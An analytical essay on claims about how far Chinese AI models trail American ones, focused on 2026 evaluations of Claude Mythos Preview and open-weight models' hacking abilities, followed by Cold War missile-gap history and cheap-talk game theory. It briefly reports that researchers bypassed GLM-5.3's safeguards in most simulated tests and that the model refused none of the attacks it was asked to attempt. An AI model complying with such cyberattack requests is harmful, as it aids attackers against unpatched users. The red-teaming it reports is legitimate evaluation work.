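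How accurate a claimed lead looks can depend heavily on the exact day. Hassabis's figure was a third too low when he gave it on 20 January 2026, but almost exactly right a week later. When he spoke, no Chinese model had matched o3, which was nine months old. Moonshot then released Kimi K2.5, which beat o3 and o3-pro but not GPT-5, and the gap fell to just under six months.

Estimates seem to have improved after January 2025, but the comparison has only one figure from before that date. Speakers also had more evidence later, because several groups had begun publishing measurements. Answering "six months" on each occasion since May 2025 would have been about as accurate as the estimates in the table, because the measured gap was five or six months every time except in January 2026.

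People keep saying that China is "six months" behind in AI, much as they kept saying that the Soviet Union was "five years" from a bomb. The Soviet forecast was bound to fail eventually because the Soviet Union had to build the bomb only once, but "six months behind" can stay true for years because the best AI models keep improving. During that time, China may match every American model that existed when somebody first made the claim.

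The figures from 2025 look less accurate as forecasts. Recorded Future and Sacks both put the American lead at three to six months, but China took about nine and seven months, respectively, to match the best American models of those dates. Neither claimed to be forecasting, so this isn't really an error on their part. But an official who used either figure to estimate how long American defenders had to prepare would have expected too little time, and one who used Schmidt's figure would have expected far too much.

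On any one date, numerical estimates of the gap differed less than verbal descriptions of it. From May 2025 onwards, every numerical estimate of the current gap was between three and six months, while the descriptions ranged from Huang's "nanoseconds" to Trump's "a tremendous amount". Huang presumably didn't mean nanoseconds literally, and Trump may have been thinking of chips, but listeners couldn't work out a date from either phrase.

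Nine of the 14 claims give a figure in months or years, and only six of those allow a ratio to be calculated for the gap at the time. None meets all five conditions for a checkable claim. Sheehan said a lead would end when a Chinese company matched the best new American model, but didn't say how to judge a match. Recorded Future said what its estimate was based on and called it "likely", but didn't name a model. Every ratio for China in the table therefore depends on a scale that the speaker didn't choose. The same claimed leads could look too long on Arena's ratings or the Artificial Analysis index, which have sometimes shown smaller gaps.

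scaling01's forecast of March 2027 for a Chinese match to Claude Mythos Preview is more specific than any of these claims. It names the model, the adversary, the scale and the month, and lacks only a probability.

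## Claude Mythos and the defenders' window, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at hacking that the company decided not to release it to the public. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations, with up to $100 million of free use. The aim was to give defenders time to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything as capable. By the end of September, Anthropic considered a freely available Chinese model comparable to Mythos Preview.

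Three claims about Anthropic's lead appeared that spring. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models in cyber capability. OpenAI was reportedly six months behind. On 5 May Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Chinese models were six to twelve months behind. The first claim describes a lead in score and gives no length of time. The other two give an adversary and a period, but don't define what would count as catching up.

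### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic described Claude Mythos as "a leap" in both finding software flaws and exploiting them. An attacker needs both skills, but a model can be much better at one than the other.

Some of the earliest outside evidence came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI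 could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended one.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into a specialised version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At the usual pace, the best model would have reached Mythos Preview's score in about November 2026. A rival may also be ahead of the trend, so the seven months don't measure Mythos Preview's lead over any particular rival.

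One of the benchmarks that contributed most to the jump was Anthropic's own, but AISI's simulated networks and two other outside benchmarks also contributed, so Anthropic's claim about exploits was right.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks. But both organisations were also searching much harder than before, and nobody ran an older model with the same budget for comparison. The start-up AISLE claims some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

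The most awkward case for Anthropic is curl, a heavily audited data transfer program that developers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage probably lies mainly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. That could still save defenders a lot of time, but it is a smaller advance than Anthropic described.

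### OpenAI and the two versions of Mythos Preview

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. It scored about the same as Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, which sceptics took as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated.

Part of the confusion arose because Mythos Preview had two versions. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version, saved during development, from the much stronger one that Glasswing participants received in April. Some testers had used the early version, which really was close to GPT-5.5. AISI's first report was probably about this version too. In that report, Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network. The April version later completed it in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. In May, AISI researchers said that the newer version carried out attacks the earlier one couldn't,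 according to a news item carried with The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*.

The benchmarks also caused confusion, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on several of them. In July CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published results on two harder ones. On ExploitBench, where models build exploits for flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview scored 65.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

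Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend, compared with seven for Mythos Preview. Allowing for the 16 days between them, OpenAI was behind by about four months of normal progress. The confidence intervals are wide enough to include six months, so the reported figure was a reasonable description of the gap in April, though perhaps a little long.

It was less accurate as a forecast. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out on 9 July and scored 76.5% on ExploitBench in figures published by the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test slightly differently, but a 19-point margin over Mythos Preview is too large for that to matter much. OpenAI therefore caught up in exploit development within about three months, half the reported lead. Anyone who had seen only the early version would say OpenAI caught up in 16 days.

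### The headline in June

In late June, less than three months after the Glasswing announcement, news outlets reported that China had caught up. Z.ai had released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June. Two weeks later, ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report. Despite its headline, the article said that researchers had found GLM-5.2 on a par with Mythos only "in some bug-finding scenarios" and behind the American companies in other areas.

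Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) names two companies whose tests supported the idea, Semgrep and Graphistry. Semgrep tested how well models find a common flaw that lets a website's users open other people's records by changing a number in a request. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives the scores, which combine the share of flaws a tool finds with the share of its reports that are correct. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, and two set-ups of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, scored 37% and 28%. GLM-5.2 was two points ahead of the better Claude set-up, while the two Claude set-ups were nine points apart. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%, so the software around a model may have mattered more than the model.

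In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems. With so few problems, the margin of error on its success rate is about 13 percentage points either way, so models could easily appear "on par" even if their abilities differed. The test also measured how well models investigate attacks, not how well they carry them out. Axios compares GLM-5.2 with two American models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are both weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits.

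GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview on that skill, the one that had worried Anthropic. CAISI gave it 21.4% on ExploitBench, well under half of Mythos Preview's score. The June headline was wrong about Mythos, although the tests behind it showed that a free model had become useful for some security work.

### The measured gap in July

In July, AISI published the most careful study of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models to find which ones the two open models matched.

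The first part used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and eight for experts. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

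The second part used simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model even when it was released. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track of a long plan.

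Overall, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, both open models.

AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The warning was sensible because the study showed how quickly open models had reached the level of February 2026, and the frontier had since advanced unusually fast. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open models would match it between early August and early November.

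Also in July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on the 16th. It scored 32% on ExploitBench. The best American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The leading American models built the most dangerous kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 built none.

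Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones. UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In April, Mythos Preview was the only model that could do so, and AISI described it as able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own. In July the two institutes used the same words about Kimi K3. By that test, Anthropic's lead over China had lasted just over three months, though Anthropic was still ahead at running code on the target.

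### GLM-5.3 and its maker's claims

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, while giving selected security partners access. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had criticised Anthropic's approach, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have such tools too. Z.ai nevertheless briefly took much the same approach with its two-week defenders' window.

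Claims by labs that trail the leaders deserve the same scrutiny as the leaders' claims. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the model "state of the art" at discovering vulnerabilities because it scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, ahead of Claude Fable 5 (83.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). These differences are too small to mean anything, even with 1,507 tasks. The benchmark also doesn't test discovery, because it gives the model a description of a known flaw and asks it to make the program crash. noze's *GLM-5.3* makes this point, and adds that when the benchmark's creators did look for new flaws, 759 crashes yielded only nine confirmed zero-days.

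However, the same model card shows GLM-5.3 well behind on the two harder benchmarks. On ExploitGym it built 130 working exploits within a six-hour limit, compared with 247 for Fable 5 and 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company could have left these numbers out, which suggests that it wasn't trying only to look good.

The ExploitBench scores can be compared with those from the two government institutes. All figures are percentages.

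| Model | CAISI | UK AISI and CAISI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 24 | 24.4 |
| Kimi K3 | | 32 | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | | |
| GLM-5.3 | | | 54.4 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 76.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | | | 78.0 |

Z.ai's figures are two or three points higher than CAISI's for the two models that they both list. GLM-5.3 would therefore score perhaps 51% or 52% on CAISI's scale, clearly above GPT-5.5 and slightly below Mythos Preview.

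GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says that all the improvement came from further training. That training more than doubled the ExploitBench score in two months, so a lag measured on GLM-5.2 in July was out of date by the end of August. The model card says the hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", but Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise.

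Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, on 29 September, that Mythos Preview had given defenders a head start before attackers had similar models, but "those models have now arrived". In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

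Others put GLM-5.3 further behind. The US government estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne. Four months before its release was April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out, so the estimate could mean that GLM-5.3 had matched either of them. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored on Epoch AI's cyber index where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that would be January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced.

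Tests by the security company Irregular also suggest that GLM-5.3 trails Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the company had seen from an open model. Because it never completed the other ten, it can't have succeeded in more than 23% of its runs. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of its runs on an earlier Irregular benchmark, so GLM-5.3 did worse if the two sets of attacks were about equally hard.

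The next table collects the estimates of how far Chinese models lagged in hacking.

| Model | Released | Tester | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | AISI, narrow tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | AISI, simulated network | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | AISI, narrow tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | AISI, simulated network | Just under 7 months |
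| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | CAISI, quoted by AsiaOne | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Epoch AI (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

All of these count from release dates, which may make the Chinese companies look closer than they are. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, about six months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The organisations in Project Glasswing got Mythos Preview on 7 April, so their lead was less than five months.

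### Amodei's six to twelve months

Amodei's statement on 5 May was about right for the gap on that day, though it slightly overstated it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model AISI had tested, matched a five-month-old American model on narrow tasks and was more than seven months behind on the simulated network.

Defenders cared more about how much time they had left. If "six to twelve months" is read as a forecast of when China would match Mythos Preview, it implies a date between 5 November 2026 and 5 May 2027. Whether the forecast proves correct depends on what counts as a match.

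| Event that ends the lead | Date | Months after 5 May | Actual-to-claimed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model completes The Last Ones | 16 July (Kimi K3) | 2.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Anthropic calls a released Chinese model comparable | About 28 August (GLM-5.3) | 3.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| A Chinese model matches Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index | After GLM-5.3 | More than 3.8 | More than 0.3 |

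By Anthropic's own judgment, its chief executive had overstated the lead, and even the low end of his range was two months too long. That judgment deserves some weight because Anthropic had access to both models and was contradicting Amodei's estimate. But "comparable" is a loose standard, and 12% is less than 14%. GLM-5.3 had not caught up on Epoch AI's index, and the forecast would be right on that measure if a Chinese model did so by May 2027. As of early December, the forecast looks too long for building exploits, and it is too early to judge for hacking as a whole.

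Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's estimate of three to six months has held up better. He gave it on 14 April, when he also singled out Mythos as a breakthrough, as Curtis reports in *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. GLM-5.3's weights came out four and a half months later, the midpoint of that range. He was talking about AI in general, though, so some of the match is luck.

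A simple and fair test would be to give the April version of Mythos Preview and the best Chinese model the same tasks and budget, after deciding what score counts as a match. Cooling Tower would be a good task to include, because the April version completed it in three of ten attempts and no other model had completed it. Anthropic or an organisation it trusts with the model, such as AISI or CAISI, would have to run the test.

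The best American models had also improved, so this doesn't show that China had caught up with them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attacks in a separate assessment by Irregular, although the tests were not identical to GLM-5.3's. But an attacker doesn't need the best model to exploit a flaw that Mythos Preview could have exploited in April.

### How defenders used the window

Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but each one remains a risk until the software's maker has written a fix and users have installed it. AI made finding flaws faster, but people still had to check the reports, write and test many of the fixes, and persuade customers to update. An attacker may need only one unfixed flaw, and if makers had fixed 90% of 10,000 by the end of August, about 1,000 would have remained.

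Published flaws are a rough guide to fixes, since software makers usually publish a flaw and its fix together. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations published, and found 142% more than the 2025 average in April and 262% more in May, so defenders were evidently using the window to fix flaws. The count doesn't separate the effect of Mythos Preview from that of OpenAI's similar programme and the general rise in spending on the search for flaws. It also leaves out flaws that somebody had found but not yet published, which matter most when a window closes.

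Publishing a fix helps attackers by showing them where the flaw was. ExploitBench measures almost exactly this risk. CAISI explains that the benchmark gives a model the flawed software and its patch, then has it build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% therefore suggests that anyone with enough computing power can now turn many published fixes into at least part of an attack on people who haven't updated. WannaCry spread in 2017, two months after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used.

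The timing of disclosures therefore matters. Those published in April and May reached users while no comparable open-weight model existed. When another wave of disclosures came in October, GLM-5.3 had been free to download for more than a month. Its safeguards offer little protection. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and Irregular found that the model refused none of the attacks it was asked to attempt. If a flaw was found in the spring but disclosed in the autumn, defenders had lost most of their head start before users could install a fix.

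The delay may still have been worthwhile. Fixing a flaw in October is better than leaving it open, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. Public access to closed models also did less harm than some people had feared. Epoch AI notes that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which had been public since April without causing a catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 is weak evidence about the effects of an open model as strong as the April version of Mythos Preview, because it was less capable and its safeguards limited what users could do with it.

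The window also helped some defenders much more than others. Large companies with security teams got Mythos Preview in April. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, on 9 June, less than three months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Small organisations that run old software and update it late could do little with either model. In April, AISI advised them to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs, which they could do without knowing how long the lead would last.

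## Who states a lead, to whom, and which way it leans

Speakers may have an interest in overstating their lead, understating it, or both at once, so listeners can't simply discount every claim. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic benefited from looking far ahead of other developers because it sells AI models. It also benefited from the belief that China could soon catch up, because it was asking policymakers for tighter export controls.

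Interests can even help persuade the side in the lead that it is behind. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, but the United States had more of them by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

### The bomber gap

The missile gap grew out of an earlier false alarm about bombers. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of both. On 13 July 1955, American air attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 of the new Bison bombers. US Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. Its analysts estimated future output from the floor space of the Moscow factory, assuming that the workers would do two shifts and get steadily faster, and that a second factory would eventually open. In 1956 the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that within four or five years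 the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

American studies had also concluded that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to attack all the targets they were thought to care about. Analysts who believed the Soviets wanted this ability found the figure easy to accept.

Economists at the CIA, led by Edward Proctor, tested the Air Force's calculation against photographs of the Bison bombers' tail numbers. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building the bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force's calculation depended on batches of ten. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. Army intelligence sided with the CIA.

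The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 settled the argument. The agencies dropped their large bomber forecasts, reasoning that the Soviets had switched to missiles. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" (intercontinental ballistic missiles) and kept the number 500.

### The missile gap

In December 1957 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

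By August 1958 American radar and other sensors had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier of Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that there must have been many more. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was reliable, so six tests didn't fit with the forecast of hundreds of Soviet missiles. Lanphier was right that the two figures conflicted, but the error was in the forecast rather than the test count.

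In *Interview with Howard Stoertz* (War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, 1986), the CIA's Howard Stoertz recalled that the agencies began to disagree only around the end of 1959. They had agreed more closely before then, when they had the least information. The table shows how many ICBM launchers the agencies expected the Soviets to have, alongside the true numbers as the CIA later established them.

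| Date of estimate | Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Majority | 140 to 200 | 350 to 450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | Majority | 50 to 100 | 150 to 300 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | At least 120 | 550 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "A few" | 100 to 200 |
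| September 1961 | Majority | 10 to 25 (in September) | 75 to 125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |
| | Actual number | 4 | 91 |

The August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 figures come from the US intelligence community's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

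The ratio of actual to predicted time can't be calculated for a deficit that didn't exist, but it can be for the forecast of February 1960. The majority expected the Soviets to have at least 140 launchers in about 17 months. More than 40 months later they still had only 91, so the ratio is above 2.4. The CIA's September 1948 forecast for the Soviet atomic bomb had a ratio of 0.2. American intelligence badly overestimated how long the Soviets would take to build the bomb and, about 11 years later, badly underestimated how long they would take to deploy the launchers.

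### What each service stood to gain

The estimates of August 1960 matched the interests of the people who made them. A large Soviet missile force was the Air Force's best argument for more bombers and missiles. One proposal would have added 200 Atlas missiles for about $2.5 billion over four years, according to Time's *Atlas at the Gap*. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for the same money, so a small Soviet force suited them.

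The CIA had no weapons to buy, and its estimate fell in between. But its analysts stood to gain from finding errors in the Air Force's work, because this was a good way for the CIA to get a share of military estimating, which the armed services had kept largely to themselves.

The Army and Navy's low figures were the closest to the truth, but Kaplan writes that very few in the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously, partly because the two services so obviously benefited from them. The Navy also had a poor reputation, since its intelligence chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb.

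The Army's intelligence chief had also given a reason that others could have assessed for themselves. In a footnote to the US intelligence community's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, he argued that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Four months earlier, according to a history released by the US Department of Defense, an interagency group had reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site.

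Self-interest also explains less of the error than it seems to. For mid-1961, the Air Force's estimate was four times the Army and Navy's. But the Army and Navy, which had an interest in a low estimate, were still more than 12 times too high. Even if self-interest caused the whole difference between the services, the error they shared was much larger. For mid-1963, however, the shared error was only about a factor of two, while the services differed by a factor of three and a half.

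### The 1960 election and the satellite count

People's beliefs about the gap depended heavily on which agency they had heard from. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who hoped to run for president, got his information from Lanphier and the Air Force, as did most of the other Democrats attacking President Eisenhower's defence policy. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, which worked for the Air Force, were used to forecasts of 500 Soviet missiles. They thought they were being cautious when they checked whether their conclusions held for 250 or 150, and didn't know that some agencies expected only 50.

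Eisenhower doubted the missile gap because he had seen all the estimates and had asked an aide to find out what became of the bomber gap. But he could not publicly mention the secret U-2 spy flights that supported his doubts. His officials also contradicted one another. In early 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told senators that the Soviets would be ahead in the early 1960s by perhaps three to one, as Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* reported. A year later McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap. Gates explained that the agencies had switched from estimating what the Soviets could build to estimating what they intended to build. The change was sensible, but it came in an election year and senators were suspicious.

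RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) says the supposed missile gap influenced the very close 1960 election, which John F. Kennedy won. No one can know how many votes it moved. Kennedy had a CIA briefing during the campaign, and Day suggests in *Of myths and missiles* that a historian could check whether he toned down his claims afterwards. He would not have had to, because the official estimate still forecast well over 100 Soviet launchers by the following summer.

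Satellite photographs then largely settled the three-year argument over the size of the Soviet missile force. The first successful mission, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the great missile force was a bluff. Photographs taken that June and July showed real ICBM sites under construction, but also that many of the suspected sites were not ICBM sites. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force still dissented. They forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

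The Soviet leadership had encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts who studied the speech accepted this as fact. The bluff may have won Khrushchev some prestige, but it also helped the US Air Force argue for the missiles that left the Soviet Union further behind.

### Which lead suits whom in AI

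A similar range of speakers makes claims about who is ahead in AI. The next table separates what they have said or done from what an observer can only infer about their motives.

| Speaker | Audience | Lead that suits the speaker | On record | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Investors | Long | Altman told an investor in 2023 that it was "totally hopeless" for a small team to compete with OpenAI | That the wish to attract money shaped the answer |
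| Leading developer | Customers | Long | Anthropic sells AI models and called Mythos "a leap" | That sales shaped the wording |
| Developer resisting safety rules | Regulators | Short | Anthropic says fear of falling behind could make governments reluctant to regulate | That any developer understates its lead for this reason |
| Supporter of export controls | Officials | Real but at risk | Anthropic puts the lead at "at least several months", and at 12 to 24 months in 2028 if controls tighten | That the policy aim shaped the figures |
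| Chip seller | Officials | Very short | Huang of Nvidia said China was "nanoseconds" behind; US controls limit chip sales to China | That lost sales shaped the remark |
| Government in office | Voters | Long | Trump said the United States was leading "by a lot" | That he was claiming credit |
| Testing agency | People who set its budget | Short or at risk | NIST ties CAISI's evaluations to securing American leadership | That a worrying gap would bring CAISI more money |
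| Follower | Customers | None | DeepSeek rated its V4 close to American models two months old | That sales shaped the choice of tests |
| Follower short of chips | Suppliers and its own government | Long | Chinese executives have said they fear falling further behind for lack of computing power | That they hope to get more chips |
| Follower's state media | Foreign officials | Short | Chinese state media have suggested that export controls are futile | That they hope to get the controls lifted |

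Anthropic is the source for the statements by Chinese executives and state media, and it also suggests that the state media want to influence American policy. Anthropic has a stake in that reading, because the executives' worries support its case for controls, while the state media's argument weakens that case.

Several rows could plausibly lean the other way. A chip seller might say that China is so close that controls are useless, or so far behind that selling it chips does no harm. A supporter of controls is in the most awkward position, needing a lead long enough to show that controls work but short enough to show that they need tightening. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" but says they have loopholes, so it can cite almost any measured lead in support of its policy.

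The inferences in the table are also weaker than they look, because the numerical claims differ less than we would expect from the speakers' interests. American officials, the head of a leading laboratory and the founder of a Chinese AI company all gave figures of three to six months, and only the vague claims differed widely. Speakers with something to gain may avoid numbers because others could check them, or they may take their numbers from the same published measurements.

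### How much a biased speaker can convey

A listener who knows that a speaker wants a lead to seem a month longer than it is can't correct for this by subtracting a month from whatever the speaker says. A speaker who expects the subtraction will add two months, a listener who expects that will subtract two, and so on without end.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows some quantity and sends a message to a listener, who then acts in a way that affects them both. The speaker loses nothing by sending the message, and nobody can verify it. When the two have different interests, the speaker reveals only which of several ranges the quantity lies in.

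In the standard example, set out in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), the listener wants to choose an action *a* equal to the true quantity θ, and the speaker wants *a* to equal θ + *b*, where *b* is the bias. Each loses the square of the distance between *a* and the action they prefer. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the ranges can be worked out in three steps.

1. A listener who learns only the range does best to act on its midpoint.
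2. A speaker whose θ lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between them, or speakers near the boundary would switch. Their preferred action, θ + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each range 4*b* longer than the one below it.
3. For *N* such ranges to fit between 0 and 1, 2*bN*(*N* − 1) must be less than 1.

With a bias of 0.05, at most three ranges fit, so the listener can believe at most three distinct messages. With a bias of 0.25, a single range covers everything, so the message carries no information.

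To apply this to a claim of "six months", suppose that a lead could be anything from 0 to 20 months and that the speaker wants the listener to plan on one month more than the true lead. One month is 0.05 of that range, so three messages are possible.

| What the speaker says | What it conveys | Listener's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| "We are barely ahead" | 0 to 2.7 months | 1.3 months |
| "We are six months ahead" | 2.7 to 9.3 months | 6 months |
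| "We are over a year ahead" | 9.3 to 20 months | 14.7 months |

Six months is still the best guess, but the claim is much less precise than it sounds. If the speaker's bias is one month, the listener's typical error (the root mean square) is about two and a half months, compared with almost six for a listener who has heard nothing. If the bias were five months, the claim of "six months" would convey nothing, and the listener should keep assuming ten months, the middle of the scale.

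The ranges are reversed for a speaker who wants the lead to seem one month shorter. "Six months" from that speaker means anything from 0 to 10.7 months, with a best guess of 5.3.

In both cases the ranges are narrowest at the end the speaker would rather not report. An admission is therefore more informative than a boast, provided the speaker knows the truth. McElroy's forecast of a three-to-one Soviet advantage was an admission, since it embarrassed the administration he served, but it was badly wrong because he relied on a bad estimate.

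The model assumes that the listener knows the size of the bias, which is seldom true of claims about AI. It also assumes that the speaker loses nothing by lying. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes versions that relax these assumptions. If the listener isn't sure whether the speaker is biased, an unbiased speaker can still convey low values exactly, but not high ones. An honest developer suspected of boasting could then be fully believed only when its lead was short. But if a speaker cares enough about seeming honest, the listener can learn the whole truth.

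*How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends the model to several listeners and finds that a public message can be informative when private ones would not be. A developer might want to tell investors that its lead is long and regulators that it is short. If it has to tell both the same thing, exaggerating to please one group harms it with the other. A lead stated publicly may therefore deserve more trust than one stated in a private briefing.

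### Errors that need no motive

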